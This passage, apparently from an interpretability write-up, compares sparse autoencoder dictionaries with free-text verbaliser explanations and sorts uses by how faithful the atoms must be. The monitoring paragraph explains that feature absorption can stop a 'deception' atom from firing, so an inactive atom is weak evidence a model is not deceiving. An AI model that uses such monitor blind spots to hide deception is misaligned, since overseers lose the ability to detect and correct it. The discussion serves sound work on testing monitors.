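A dictionary is also more convenient than text in some ways. Each atom has a fixed direction that researchers can remove or add, and they can count how often the atom fires across millions of documents. To count free-text explanations, someone first has to decide which ones mean the same thing. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each vector, so running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, while a sparse autoencoder needs only one pass through a small network.

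### Which uses need true units

A dictionary only has to be a useful index when people use it to search a collection of texts, clean a data set or suggest hypotheses. Its atoms can overlap, split or differ between training runs, provided that someone checks each finding against the texts. Steering likewise needs only a direction that produces the desired behaviour with tolerable side effects, and researchers can measure both without settling whether the direction is a feature.

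Monitoring is harder, because absorption can keep a general atom from activating in some of the cases a monitor should catch. A group of atoms or an ordinary probe may work better, and testing on labelled examples can show how often a monitor fails. Without such tests, an inactive "deception" atom is weak evidence that a model is not deceiving anyone.

The most demanding use of atoms is to explain a model's computation as a series of steps between them. The atoms must match the parts the model computes with, not just factors in the data such as "blue" and "square", and interventions must change one part without changing the others. Otherwise the explanation may predict the output correctly but describe steps the model never takes.
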